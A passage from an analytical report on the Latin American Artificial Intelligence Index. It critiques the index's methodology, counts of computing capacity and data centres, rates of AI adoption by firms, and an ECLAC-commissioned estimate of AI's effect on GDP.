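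Soto and colleagues warned in the 2025 country profiles that scores from different editions are not directly comparable, because they reflect changes in the method as well as in the countries. The index covered 12 countries in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 2025, and 20 in 2026. The 2026 edition also added a measure of whether people can afford paid generative AI tools and expanded its measurement of computing and professional skills, TeleSemana reported.

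Adding a country to the index can change the scores of the others because the highest and lowest values set the scale. Suppose three countries have 10, 30 and 50 researchers per million people. The middle one scores 50. If a fourth country joins with 90, the middle one's score drops to 25, even though it still has 30 researchers per million.

Changes in a data source can have a similar effect. The regional data score rose from 35.7 to 47.73, which ILIA's summary of the enabling factors attributes to improvements in countries' capacities and governance. But according to the annex, the Global Data Barometer, the source of those figures, had reorganised its measurements and dropped a category, so the team had to calculate the scores differently. Some of the rise may be real, but the two scores alone don't show how much.

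The 2024 edition also contained mistakes. ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) Reconfirms Chile, Brazil and Uruguay* (2024) gave Chile 73.07 points, which Soto and colleagues later corrected to 70.19. The index team had left conference papers out of the research score and counted research again under innovation. It had also divided Colombia's number of "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion) by Chile's population because cells had shifted in a spreadsheet.

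The corrections lowered every country's score by between 1.6 and 5 points but left the top 15 places unchanged. Chile's 2025 score was 70.56, according to Ekos Negocios' *Ecuador se ubica en la mitad baja del ranking regional*. That is slightly higher than its corrected 2024 score, though lower than the original one.

Soto and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the errors, and they have since moved much of the work from spreadsheets to code. However, their table of corrections gives Uruguay 52.84 points for unicorns although it lists none there. This problem affects one of more than 100 sub-indicators, so the total would hardly change, but it is another reason not to read much into a difference of half a point.

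Ranks are also hard to compare from year to year. Paraguay ranked 14th of 19 countries in 2025, with 31.20 points (Michelena, *Ranking IA*, 2026), and 14th of 20 in 2026, with 32.6 points (Michelena, *Paraguay tiene la energía, pero no la IA*, 2026). Its score rose by 1.4 points, less than the average rise among the 19 countries, but its rank stayed the same, with one more country below it.

### Regional and world standing

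For most measurements, the best-performing country in Latin America and the Caribbean sets the top of the scale, so Chile's 71.4 points do not mean it is 71% of the way to the world's best. Corvalán noted that Chile leads the region but is well behind European and Asian countries in infrastructure, research and adoption.

For 2026, CENIA and ECLAC added Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore to selected measurements to show this distance. According to TeleSemana, these five countries hold important positions in the global AI supply chain. That is a good reason to include Germany and Singapore, but a weaker one for Portugal. Spain and Portugal may be more useful because they share languages with most of the region. Estonia may be more useful because it has built unusually good digital public services with a population of 1.3 million.

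All five are rich, however, so a comparison with them partly measures income. Comparing the region with Malaysia, Turkey or Vietnam would better show whether it is doing badly for its level of development. The United States and China are also missing, although ECLAC compares the region with them when it discusses patents and models.

Other indices cover more of the world. *Tendencias de la IA en LAC*, a report by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), lists indices by Stanford University, the consultancy Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) alongside ILIA. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics.

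The IMF's index is better for comparing Chile with Malaysia, because it scores both on the same scale. ILIA has much more detail on the region, including how people use AI websites and which governments have an AI strategy. Stanford's index lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes, an improvement ILIA could easily copy.

### Preparedness and results

Most of ILIA's measurements describe what a country has or does, such as fast internet, master's degrees, published research or an AI strategy. They do not show whether AI has made its firms more productive or its hospitals better. A government can raise its governance score fairly quickly by writing a strategy, and Murillo attributes Costa Rica's score of 80.5 largely to its national AI strategy.

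Even the measurements of adoption can be hard to interpret. Venezuela had the fewest visits to AI websites per internet user in 2025, at 1.1, but its score for the use of AI by industry, 72.96, was the third highest in the region. A problem with the data seems more likely than industry using AI intensively while the public barely does. The same dimension includes figures on high-technology employment and manufacturing, which are weak evidence of whether a factory uses AI.

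Economists have long criticised this kind of index. In a 2008 handbook, the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre warned that composite indicators can invite simplistic conclusions and hide serious failings in one area behind strengths in another. They recommended testing how the ranking changes with the method. Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, objected that the makers of such indices rarely explain the trade-offs their weights imply. In ILIA, a country can make up for losing 10 points in enabling factors by gaining 16 in governance, a trade-off that CENIA and ECLAC have not justified.

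The index's makers share some of these doubts. The appendix to the *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had a section on methodological challenges for future versions. In the 2025 edition, Soto and Rodrigo Durán, who directed it, recommended adding measures of how well people use AI, to avoid "overly optimistic extrapolations that lack empirical support".

A government will usually learn more from its scores on separate indicators than from its rank. Costa Rica scores 80.5 for governance but 45.0 for research, development and adoption, which suggests that another strategy document is not its most pressing need. According to the 2026 report, as quoted by Murillo, there is no single path to a high level of AI development, since some countries rely on large markets and others on institutions or research.

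## Computing power, connectivity and data centres

Computing power has little weight in ILIA's scores, but a shortage of it is hard to compensate for. Infrastructure sets the upper limit on what a country can develop, as CENIA said when it presented the 2025 edition, and internet access does little to raise that limit.

### From the power station to the answer

When a teacher in Tegucigalpa asks a chatbot for a maths exercise, her phone sends the question by radio to a mast. Fibre-optic cables then carry it, often under the sea, to a data centre that may be in Virginia or São Paulo. There, a group of GPUs runs the question through the model's parameters and produces the answer one piece of a word at a time. The phone and the cables carry only a few kilobytes of text, so a cheap phone on an old network is enough.

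A GPU in an AI data centre, with its share of the server around it, draws between one and two kilowatts, about as much as an electric heater left on all the time. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, which operators remove with fans, chilled liquid or evaporating water. Training also requires thousands of GPUs to exchange results many times a second, which a million phones could not do even with excellent connections. The GPUs therefore usually sit close together, linked by special cables.

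A region can use a lot of AI with very little hardware of its own. ECLAC found in 2025 that Latin America and the Caribbean accounted for a larger share of visits to AI services than of the world's internet users, and much of the computing for those visits could have taken place elsewhere.

Latin America and the Caribbean have done well on basic connectivity. Mobile service reaches 95% of people and 80% use the internet, according to the ILIA 2026 figures in TeleSemana. Most people who are offline therefore live within reach of a signal, and new masts alone would not bring them online. 5G, a faster generation of mobile network, reaches only 28% of people on average. Text chatbots work well on 4G, so limited 5G coverage matters less for AI than it may seem.

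Price is a bigger obstacle. Fixed broadband costs an average of 4.7% of monthly income per head, against a recommended maximum of 2%, and 85% of the countries exceed that maximum. CENIA's *Ficha Brasil* (2024) put the figure at 3.05% even in Brazil, where broadband was much more affordable than the regional average. These percentages are based on average income, so in a country at the regional average, a person with half that income would have to spend 9.4% of it on a connection, although a family can share one. Cheaper broadband would help such families use AI, but it would not increase the country's supply of GPUs.

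### Where the region's GPUs are

Brazil has 87.7% of the GPUs and 92% of the processing capacity that CENIA and ECLAC counted in 20 countries for ILIA 2026, but only about a third of those countries' population. Per inhabitant, it has about 14 times as many of the counted GPUs as the other 19 countries combined.

The 2025 edition gave a more hopeful picture of the smaller countries. Soto and colleagues singled out Uruguay, Costa Rica and Colombia for their GPUs per inhabitant, and ILIA's summary of the enabling factors described this as an opening for smaller economies. Based on the 2026 shares, Colombia would need about 22% of the region's GPUs to match Brazil per inhabitant, but the 19 countries outside Brazil have only 12.3% between them. Uruguay would need just 1.4%, so it could still be level with Brazil or ahead. The 2025 team left out the GPUs in three Brazilian clusters, which may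 explain why Brazil looked weaker then.

In 2025, more than half of the region had no high-performance computers, which divide a very large calculation among many processors. CENIA also wrote that Brazil had 17 times the capacity of the country with the lowest figure. The numbers in ILIA's summary suggest that this country was Mexico, which ranked third, so the comparison leaves out the countries with no capacity.

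Press accounts of the 2026 launch disagree about what another figure, "29 times", compares. According to Canal-AR, the comparison countries outside the region have on average about 29 times as many GPUs per million inhabitants as the region. TeleSemana wrote that Germany is 29 times larger than Brazil, without giving a unit. Canal-AR's version is almost certainly right, because it gives the unit and fits the purpose of the comparison countries, which is to show how far the whole region lags behind them. TeleSemana published its article during the event and also printed some of the index scores as percentages.

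Arithmetic supports this conclusion. If Germany had 29 times as many GPUs as Brazil, it would have roughly 190 times as many per inhabitant as the region. Even if the other four comparison countries had no GPUs, the average for the five would be at least 38 times the region's, so Canal-AR's figure could not be correct.

Assuming Canal-AR's figure compares those countries with the region as a whole, they have about 11 times as many GPUs per person as Brazil and nearly 160 times as many as the rest of the region.

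### What the count leaves out

The news agency IPS described Brazil's shares as shares of the hardware considered in the study. This qualification matters because much of the index's information on computing comes from lists of supercomputers. SCALAC, the academic consortium that supplied the list for 2025, has members who know these machines well but are less likely to know how many GPUs cloud companies have installed in the region.

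In the 2024 edition, CENIA's computing indicator took some account of commercial services by including scores for cloud services and certified data centres as well as high-performance computing. Brazil's score for high-performance computing was almost ten times the regional average, but its total for computing was only 37.65 because it got 35.00 for cloud services, close to the average, and 8.70 for certified data centres. But the cloud score does not show how many GPUs those services have.

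Many of the machines on the lists are also closed to most people. Brazil had eight of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2024, ranking 12th, between Poland and the United Arab Emirates (SCALAC, 2024). Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, owned most of them and uses such machines to look for oil in seismic data. They count towards Brazil's capacity, but universities in Brazil and neighbouring countries do not have automatic access to them.

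Commercial GPUs, by contrast, may be missing from the count even though anyone with a credit card can rent them. A researcher in Guatemala could rent eight for a week for about $4,000, at $3 an hour each. That is a lot for many universities in the region, but far less than the cost of a supercomputer. Renting is a poor solution for confidential medical records that must legally stay in the country, and for institutions that cannot pay in dollars.

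Argentina's maximum score for the capacity of ordinary processors (CPUs) may actually reflect a single supercomputer, Clementina XXI, which gets most of its speed from graphics processors (GPUs). Canal-AR put the CPU capacity behind the score at about 15,000 teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second), which is very close to the peak speed that Argentina's government has given for that machine.

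The GPU count is therefore most useful as a rough guide to research computing, since it doesn't reliably show how much AI a company in the region could run at short notice.

### Training a model and running it

Katz expects the region to have enough infrastructure to run models until about the end of the decade. Simple estimates show how consistent this is with ECLAC's concern about computing power.

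Engineers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token a model produces, the computer performs about two calculations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six per parameter for each token in the training material, because the computer also has to work out how to change every parameter:

calculations to run a model ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens produced

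calculations to train it ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens in the training material

The table applies these rules to a model with 70 billion parameters, which is fairly large for a model that anyone can download. It assumes a machine with 140 GPUs, which would cost roughly $7 million at $50,000 each, including servers and cables. Each GPU performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second in training and half as many when answering questions.

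| Task | Calculations | Time on 140 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Write an answer of 500 tokens | 7 × 10¹³ | a few thousandths of a second of the machine's capacity |
| Train an existing model further on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | about 2 hours |
| Train the model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 3½ years |

Training a model from scratch takes as many calculations as answering 90 billion questions. A country could easily have enough GPUs to answer all its citizens' questions with a model and still be unable to train that model. Leading companies train on far more GPUs, partly because a model that took three and a half years to train would be out of date before anyone used it.

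Katz's claim is plausible for ordinary chatbots. If 100 million people each asked this model ten questions a day, about 4,000 GPUs could produce the answers, or perhaps twice as many to handle peak hours. Commercial data centres in the region could probably house them.

The estimate would rise if people used AI agents, programs that work through long tasks in many steps. One task might require 500,000 tokens, a thousand times as many as a short answer. If only one request in a hundred became such a task, the number of GPUs needed would rise from 4,000 to about 44,000. More efficient models and chips would reduce that number. Katz's forecast therefore depends heavily on how people will use AI in 2029, and companies are already selling agents to the public. The forecast seems more reliable for the next year or two than for the rest of the decade.

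Katz was also cautious for economic reasons. According to TeleSemana, he said that the profitability and investment challenges lie in processing, meaning data centres, and that the region does not yet have the scale for this business. GPUs lose value quickly because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A government that buys in 2027 for the demand it expects in 2030 may by then own half-empty racks of old chips.

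ECLAC's case is strongest for research and for adapting models. Scientists need to run many experiments, most of which fail, and often cannot predict how much computing they will use. But the table suggests that much of this work is feasible for the region. Training an existing model further on a country's laws or medical texts takes hours on a machine that a middle-sized country could afford, provided it has the texts and people who know how to use them. The difference between training and running models explains most of the disagreement with Katz, but it does not show that the region needs computers on the scale of the leading AI companies. ECLAC would make its case clearer by saying how much capacity it wants and for which tasks.

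According to 24 Horas, the subtitle of ECLAC's December 2026 report on high-performance computing lists the state of the art, prospects and "opportunities for cooperation". Cooperation makes sense because demand for research computing comes in bursts. A small country's scientists might fill a large machine for three weeks and then leave it idle for two months, while scientists in ten countries could keep it busy all year. Chile already shares computing among 45 institutions through its national high-performance computing laboratory. Sharing across borders would also require governments to agree on who pays, whose work runs first and which country's law protects the data.

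SCALAC (2025) argued for building more on political grounds, because international politics had exposed the region's digital dependence. It said that no country except Brazil had shown potential for technological autonomy or a definite reduction in its dependence. Brazil is only a partial exception, since its supercomputers also run on foreign chips. Shared machines would depend on foreign chips too, although their owners could keep using those already installed.

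### Who gains from a data centre

Latin America and the Caribbean have 4.8% of the world's data-centre infrastructure and the United States has 38.5%, according to United Nations Development Programme figures in Diario Digital's *América Latina y el Caribe solo alberga 4,8 % de infraestructura* (2025). The region produces 6.6% of the world's GDP, Soto and colleagues noted, so its share of this infrastructure is somewhat smaller than its share of the world economy. The gap in GPUs is much wider. Most data centres store files, run websites and process payments on ordinary computers, so a country can have many of them without much capacity for AI.

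Private companies are paying for nearly all the growth. Soto and Durán counted almost $200 million of public investment in data centres in 2025, while companies announced more than $8 billion over ten years. Companies do not always build what they announce, but even a quarter of that sum would be ten times the public investment. The UN programme expected the regional market to grow from $5–6 billion in 2023 to about $10 billion in 2029.

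The industry is also concentrated. Soto and colleagues found it to be robust only in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. *Qué países lideran en América Latina la expansión de centros de datos* (Escobar, 2026) attributes the high investment in countries such as Mexico and Colombia to their energy capacity, water sources and connectivity. Local people also need that electricity and water. Only one in five data centres in the region meets international sustainability standards, and most policies on AI and digitalisation leave out environmental impact.

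A host country's benefits depend on who owns the machines and who may use them. Chile's economic development agency, Corfo, opened a call for a national supercomputing facility for AI and offered $7 million towards it. The winner would build and manage the facility in Chile. Mediabanco described it as a single platform on which Chilean start-ups and companies would develop AI products that can compete abroad. Chile would gain engineers with experience of running such a machine, as well as computing time for its own firms.

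Power and water use would be small. If the whole $7 million were spent on the 140 GPUs in the table, they would use about 1.8 million kilowatt-hours a year with cooling, roughly as much as 800 Chilean homes. At 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, the bill would be about $220,000. Evaporative cooling might use 9,000 litres of water a day, about what 50 people use at home, while a closed circuit would use almost none. Replacing the GPUs would cost much more. If they last five years, Chile would have to set aside $1.4 million a year for new ones, which a one-off grant does not cover.

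In 2024, Google began building an $850 million data centre in Canelones, Uruguay, in a free zone where companies pay few taxes. Google owns the machines and uses them for its own services and its cloud customers worldwide. Uruguay gets construction work, some permanent jobs and a large customer for its mostly renewable electricity. Uruguayan start-ups can rent capacity from Google, but they could already do so before the data centre existed.

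The main controversy in Canelones was over water. Google's first design would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, according to Uruguay's environment ministry, or as much as 55,000 people use at home. Many Uruguayans objected, especially during the 2023 drought, when tap water in Montevideo turned salty. Google then switched to air cooling, which needs very little water but usually more electricity. The change shows that a government and its citizens can get better terms if they know what a project will use before they approve it.

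Llinás's warning that the region's countries should not "serve only as territorial spaces" for data centres applies to projects like this one. He also asked for a say over data, which would help, for example, a health ministry that stored its records there and wanted to move them to another company, but would not give Uruguayan researchers time on Google's GPUs.

A government that wants computing capacity from foreign investors has to ask for it separately. Brazil's government did so in September 2025, when it announced Redata, which offers tax relief on data-centre equipment. In return, companies would have to offer at least 10% of their capacity to the domestic market, use clean electricity, keep within a strict limit on water use and fund research in Brazil. The capacity condition is useful if local customers would otherwise have to wait behind foreign ones. But if the capacity is sold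 at market prices, the condition would help a Brazilian bank more than a university with no computing budget.

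## Use of AI by firms and its effect on productivity

Most firms in Latin America and the Caribbean do not use AI, so they would gain little from more computing capacity now. For ILIA 2026, ECLAC and CENIA estimated that 27.6% of large firms, 12.8% of medium-sized firms and 6.8% of small firms use it, according to the Jamaica Gleaner. Uruguay has the highest rate in each group, TeleSemana reported.

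### How many firms use AI

These percentages are rough because official statistics on AI use are scarce in the region. Brazil is the best-documented exception. Its statistics office, IBGE, surveyed industrial firms with 100 or more workers and found that the share using AI rose from 16.9% in 2022 to 41.9% in 2024. The 2024 share is well above the regional estimate for large firms in 2026, although it leaves out shops and most services.

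Survey results also depend heavily on what counts as use. INE's *Nuevos usos TIC en las empresas 2026* (2026), from Spain's official survey, lists uses such as analysing written text, generating images and recognising objects in pictures. Under the EU's rules for these surveys, one such use is enough for a firm to count as an AI user, so a company that makes a few advertisements with AI counts the same as a bank that checks every loan with it.

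Other surveys give much higher figures. Meta and the Linux Foundation, a software industry group, found that 47% of the region's organisations use some type of AI, according to Inversor Latam's *La IA continúa ganando espacio en las empresas latinoamericanas* (2026). Meta develops AI models and has an interest in a high number, but a looser definition of AI use may explain as much of the difference. *Startups x IA* (Stubrin, Asinsten and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation laboratory, found that 85% of the start-ups surveyed use generative AI. Start-ups are a tiny and unusual group of firms, so this figure is weak evidence about other firms.

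National surveys show roughly how far ahead the comparison countries are, though the years and the definitions differ.

| Place | Year | Firms covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2026 | Large | 27.6% |
| | | Medium-sized | 12.8% |
| | | Small | 6.8% |
| Spain | 2024 | 10 or more employees | 11.4% |
| | 2026 | 10 or more employees | 33.6% |
| Germany | 2024 | 10 or more employees | about 20% |
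| Estonia | 2024 | 10 or more employees | about 14% |
| Portugal | 2024 | 10 or more employees | about 9% |
| Singapore | 2024 | Small and medium-sized | 14.5% |
| | | Larger | 62.5% |

If 85% of Latin American firms with ten or more employees are small, 12% medium-sized and 3% large, which is close to the mix in Spain, the regional estimates imply that about 8% of them use AI, a quarter of Spain's share. Spain's share was 11.4% in 2024, according to Qué!'s *El 11,4% de las empresas españolas ya utiliza inteligencia artificial* (2026), so it almost tripled in two years. If Latin American firms follow the same path, they are only two or three years behind. Some may not, since even within Spain adoption ranges from 40% in Catalonia and Madrid to 21% in Cantabria and 8% in Melilla, according to Nova Ciencia's *El uso de la IA se dispara en las empresas españolas* (2026).

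The difference between large and small firms is also less striking than it looks, because a large firm has more teams in which somebody might start using AI. If a large firm consisted of just five teams, each as likely as a small firm to use AI, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 30%, slightly more than the 27.6% that ECLAC and CENIA estimated for large firms. The figures therefore do not show that a typical team in a large firm uses AI more than a typical small firm does.

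### Workers and their employers

Individuals use AI much more widely than firms do. In Panama, 20.3% of people aged 15 to 64 actively use generative AI, according to Newsroom Panama's *How Prepared is Panama to Harness the Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The World Bank put the regional figure at 17% in October 2026, as Pacheco Pazmiño reported in *IA avanza en América Latina* (2026).

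Microsoft estimates that 17.8% of working-age people in Mexico have used a generative AI product, a lower share than in Uruguay, Colombia, Panama, Chile and Argentina. El Cronista's *México se queda atrás en la carrera por la IA* describes this as the share of the workforce that uses AI for work, but Microsoft counts use for any purpose, such as a student getting help with an essay.

The share of people who use AI is not directly comparable with the share of firms that do. If every worker had a 17% chance of being a user, about 84% of ten-person firms would employ at least one. Users are more common in offices than on building sites, so the real share must be lower. Still, many firms counted as not using AI probably have employees who use it.

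Sebastián Adasme, CENIA's head of studies, called this slightly paradoxical in a radio interview that Cooperativa's *CENIA* (2026) summarises. He said workers are using ChatGPT, Claude and similar services for their own tasks, but their employers have not built AI into their workflows or the way they organise work. He does not expect an effect on productivity until they do. CENIA is still studying how use turns into productivity, which Adasme said is not easy to measure, so his explanation is a well-informed hypothesis.

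Employees' private use of AI has other limits. An employee who finds a faster way to prepare quotations may keep it to herself, so nobody else in the firm learns it. If she pastes a customer's contract into a personal account, the firm cannot check what happens to the contract.

### What holds small firms back

Paid AI tools are relatively expensive in the region, and TeleSemana linked their price to wider gaps between women and men. A personal subscription commonly costs $20 a month, which is 0.4% of income for someone earning $5,000 a month but 5% for someone earning $400. Women earn less on average, so the same price takes a larger share of their pay.

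Low wages also weaken an employer's reason to buy a subscription. With 160 working hours in a month, an hour of the first person's time costs about $31, so the subscription pays for itself if it saves 40 minutes a month. The second person's time costs $2.50 an hour, so the subscription has to save eight hours a month. This obstacle is probably underrated. Free versions and falling prices reduce it, but a tool that replaces labour will still be worth less where labour is cheap.

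An AI subscription is often the smallest part of the cost of adopting the technology. Bravo Acosta (2026) lists the main difficulties for the region's micro, small and medium-sized firms as poor technological infrastructure, a shortage of specialists, the cost of introducing and maintaining AI, and the extra time and money needed to integrate it with existing systems. For example, a hardware shop that keeps its stock list in a notebook has to enter every item into a computer before a program can predict what to reorder, while a large retailer did this years ago for other reasons.

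The start-ups surveyed by Stubrin and colleagues reported problems with finance, skilled staff, data privacy and models poorly suited to local conditions. Since 85% of them already use generative AI, these obstacles evidently do not prevent firms from starting to use it. They are more likely to limit later uses, such as training a model on a firm's customer records.

ECLAC commissioned a study of AI adoption by Brazilian firms from Juan Jung and Raúl Katz before the comparative study it presented in São Paulo. *Factores determinantes de la adopción de la inteligencia artificial en las empresas* (Jung and Katz, 2025) recommended more investment in digital skills, healthy competition and help in spreading the technology, above all for micro and small firms. Competition matters because a firm without rivals, such as the only sawmill in a valley, can go without AI for a long time and still keep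 its customers.

Firms' use of AI may also depend on what they produce. According to Newsroom Panama, Panama has the region's fifth-fastest fixed broadband and its second-highest number of certified data centres per inhabitant, yet it ranks 11th for adoption by firms and last for the sophistication of its production. A company that designs medical devices can use AI to work through drawings, test results and regulations, while a banana exporter has fewer such tasks, though it could still use AI to forecast demand or detect plant disease. One country cannot prove that production affects adoption, but Panama does show that good infrastructure is not enough to get firms to use AI.

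### Estimating the effect on GDP

*Impacto económico de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2025), another study that Jung and Katz wrote for ECLAC, with EU funding, is the most ambitious attempt to measure what AI has already contributed to the region's economies. It uses data from IDC, a market research company, on AI spending (servers, cloud services, software and business services) in 26 countries, six of them Latin American, from 2019 to 2023.

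The region spent $2.6 billion on AI in 2023, or 1.56% of the world total, although it produces about 6.3% of the world's GDP. To match its share of GDP, it would have had to spend $10.5 billion. Its spending had risen by only 7.3% in four years. ECLAC also reports that the 19 countries in the 2025 index received only 1.12% of the world's investment in AI. Spending is an imperfect measure of use, however, because it does not include workers' use of free chatbots.

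| Country | AI spending, 2023 ($ million) | Spending at the world's average share of GDP ($ million) | People over 25 with tertiary education | Estimated effect on GDP per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 146 | 1,014 | 28% | 237 |
| Brazil | 1,084 | 3,462 | 22% | 5,015 |
| Chile | 163 | 533 | 38% | 145 |
| Colombia | 136 | 588 | 30% | 93 |
| Mexico | 656 | 2,831 | 22% | 4,995 |
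| Peru | 77 | 425 | 15% | 221 |

To estimate the effects in the last column, Jung and Katz started with a production function, an equation that relates a country's output to what goes into producing it:

Y = A × {α[β(e^(δK × AI) × K)^θ + (1 − β)(e^(δS × AI) × S)^θ]^(ρ/θ) + (1 − α)N^ρ}^(1/ρ)

Y is GDP, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, S is the number of workers with tertiary education (the "skilled") and N is the number without it. AI is spending on artificial intelligence, and A is everything else that makes a country productive. The weights α and β set the importance of each input. AI spending makes skilled workers more productive if δS is above zero, and capital more productive if δK is above zero. The parameters θ and ρ show how easily one input can replace another, with positive values meaning that the inputs are substitutes and negative values that they work best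 together.

Jung and Katz found that AI had no effect on capital. For skilled workers, the estimated effect (δS) was statistically significant, at between 0.38 and 0.63. Capital and skilled workers appeared to complement each other, and together they could easily replace workers without tertiary education. From these results, Jung and Katz concluded that a 1% increase in AI spending is associated with a 0.036% increase in GDP.

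They concluded that if AI's benefits depend on skilled workers, countries with few of them will gain less. Because improving general education takes a long time, they also recommended technology centres for particular industries, which would train staff and managers and advise smaller firms on reorganising their work. This fits Adasme's diagnosis well, but the share of graduates cannot be the only factor, since Chile's is higher than Germany's (34%) or Italy's (21%).

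### Problems with the estimate

The figures of about $5 billion a year for Brazil and Mexico are much too high. Jung and Katz attribute $20 billion of Mexico's GDP to a $196 million rise in its yearly AI spending between 2019 and 2023. That is about $100 for every extra dollar spent, a return that few investments come near.

The 0.036% estimate rests partly on an arithmetic error. In the model, $12.8 billion more AI spending goes with roughly 10% more GDP. To express this in percentages, Jung and Katz treated $12.8 billion as a 158% increase on the average country's spending of $4.9 billion, when it is 258%. They made the same mistake with the median country, then took the midpoint of the two results, 0.01% and 0.06%. Correcting both calculations lowers the midpoint to about 0.023%.

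A larger problem is that they apply the same percentage to every country. Their model relates GDP to dollars of AI spending, and 1% more spending is $49 million in the average country but less than $1 million in Peru. If the model is used directly, Mexico's extra $196 million would be associated with about 0.15% more GDP, or $2 billion over the four years, which is a tenth of the published figure and still seems too high.

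Brazil's result depends on the starting year. Its spending fell by 3% between 2019 and 2023, so the method would have estimated a small loss of GDP over that period. Jung and Katz started instead from 2021, when spending was at its lowest, and so measured only the recovery. They did the same for Argentina, Colombia and Peru, starting from 2020. They explained this choice, but it excludes the years in which the method would have given the opposite result.

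Even if the sums were right, the model would not show that AI caused growth. Jung and Katz compared each country with its own average over the period and removed changes common to all countries in a given year. This rules out explanations such as Germany always having been richer than Peru, but not the possibility that firms buy more AI because business is good. The five years also include the pandemic, from which countries recovered at different speeds for reasons unrelated to AI.

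They tried to deal with this by using instruments, which are measurements that should affect GDP only through AI spending. Their instrument was the number of AI papers that a country's universities had published between 2005 and 2019. The idea is sensible, but strong universities can raise GDP in many other ways. The counts also appear to be fixed totals for past periods. If so, they cannot help explain why a country's spending rose between 2021 and 2022, and the analysis relies only on such changes because it compares each country with itself.

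The finding about workers without tertiary education needs similar caution. The model allows AI to make capital and skilled workers more productive but not other workers, so it could not have shown a productivity gain for a shop assistant who uses a chatbot, for example. When Jung and Katz used the instruments, their estimates of how easily these workers can be replaced became too imprecise to distinguish substitution from complementarity. Their result for ChatGPT is weaker still, because it appears only when they shorten the period to 2021–2023, which includes just one year of widespread use.

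Jung and Katz's review of earlier research has a serious flaw: it cites a discredited 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers as an example of AI helping skilled people. Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists at an American company discovered 44% more materials with AI. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he was a student, announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. Jung and Katz did not use the paper in their own calculations.

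The study is most useful for describing how little the region spends and for making a reasoned case for training. It does not establish how much AI has added to GDP.

### Other evidence on output and jobs

In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund said that AI had not played a notable role in Latin America's economy, even though the AI sector accounted for almost a third of the growth in world trade over three years, according to ABC Color's *FMI* (2026). Part of this comparison concerns selling AI equipment rather than using AI to work better. ABC Color reported that an analysis by the Inter-American Development Bank put the fall in the region's productivity at 0.4% a year.

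AI could make the firms that use it more productive without a visible effect on national figures like these. If 8% of firms, all of average size, used it and each became 10% more productive, average productivity would rise by 0.8%. Spread over several years, that gain would be too small to separate from the effects of changes in commodity prices, interest rates and the weather.

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. The World Economic Forum and McKinsey estimated that effective adoption could raise the region's productivity by 1.9% to 2.3% a year, according to Ekos Negocios' *América Latina en la era inteligente*, which would add up to 21% to 26% over a decade. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected a gain of no more than 0.71% in ten years for the United States. He multiplied the share of work tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. If AI cuts the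 cost of one-twentieth of all work by 15%, for example, total costs fall by only 0.75%. Acemoglu made his estimate before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, so his share of affected tasks now looks too low, but his method is still useful for checking larger estimates.

The best regional evidence on jobs concerns AI's possible effects. In a 2024 study for the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, Paweł Gmyrek, Hernán Winkler and Santiago Garganta estimated that generative AI could affect between 26% and 38% of jobs in the region. It could make 8% to 14% of jobs more productive and fully automate 2% to 5%. People without adequate digital access at work held nearly half of the jobs that could benefit. The study compared job descriptions with what AI can do, so its estimates do not show how many people employers have dismissed or hired. In October 2026, the World Bank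 repeated that effects will differ by type of job, as Pacheco Pazmiño reported.

An experiment in Kenya gives better evidence of cause. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave an AI adviser to randomly chosen small-business owners and compared them with owners who did not get one. They found no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by roughly 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked about harder problems and acted on advice that did not help. The numbers may differ in Honduras or Peru, and newer models give better advice. But the experiment shows how wider use can leave average output unchanged, and a similar trial with small Latin American firms would cost little compared with a supercomputer.

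### Why more use may not raise output

Saving time on one task raises a firm's output only if that task was limiting output. Suppose a furniture maker in Medellín uses AI to write quotations in ten minutes instead of an hour. If the workshop can build only 20 tables a month, it will still sell 20 tables. To benefit from the time saved, the owner would have to move the office worker to sales and hire another carpenter, or cut the office worker's hours, which would lower costs without raising output.

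Some gains also come at a competitor's expense. A restaurant with better advertisements may take diners from the one next door, which benefits its owner but not the city as a whole. Many users receive benefits that GDP does not count. Jung and Katz cite a survey of 500 Americans who valued access to ChatGPT at $50 a month, but rightly decline to apply that value to Latin America, where incomes and the available versions differ.

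According to Ekos Negocios, 59% of small and medium-sized firms report no measurable value from AI. Some may have gained without measuring it, and others may have started using AI too recently to benefit. Earlier technologies also took time to produce gains. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the machines around them.

The low adoption rates support ECLAC's warning, which Jornal de Brasília reported on 5 December 2026, that the region is missing its chance to escape the trap of low productivity. But "missing" is too final, because Spanish firms took up AI quickly between 2024 and 2026 and Latin American firms could still do the same. Wider use would not by itself mean that they had escaped the trap. ECLAC could better judge whether they had if governments surveyed the same firms every year about their use of AI, changes in how they work,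 and output per worker.

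## Skilled people, data and the Latam-GPT model

To use AI for more than a chatbot subscription, a firm needs people who can choose a model, test it and connect it to the firm's records. Latin America and the Caribbean offer many more courses to train them than two years ago. The table combines the ILIA 2026 counts reported by TeleSemana with those in *Enabling Factors*, the summary page for the index's previous edition.

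| Countries with | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the school curriculum | 2 of 19 | 6 of 19 | 11 of 20 |
| A master's programme in AI | – | 17 of 19 | 20 of 20 |
| A doctoral programme in AI | 4 of 19 | 8 of 19 | 14 of 20 |
| A specialised AI research centre | – | 11 of 19 | 13 of 20 |

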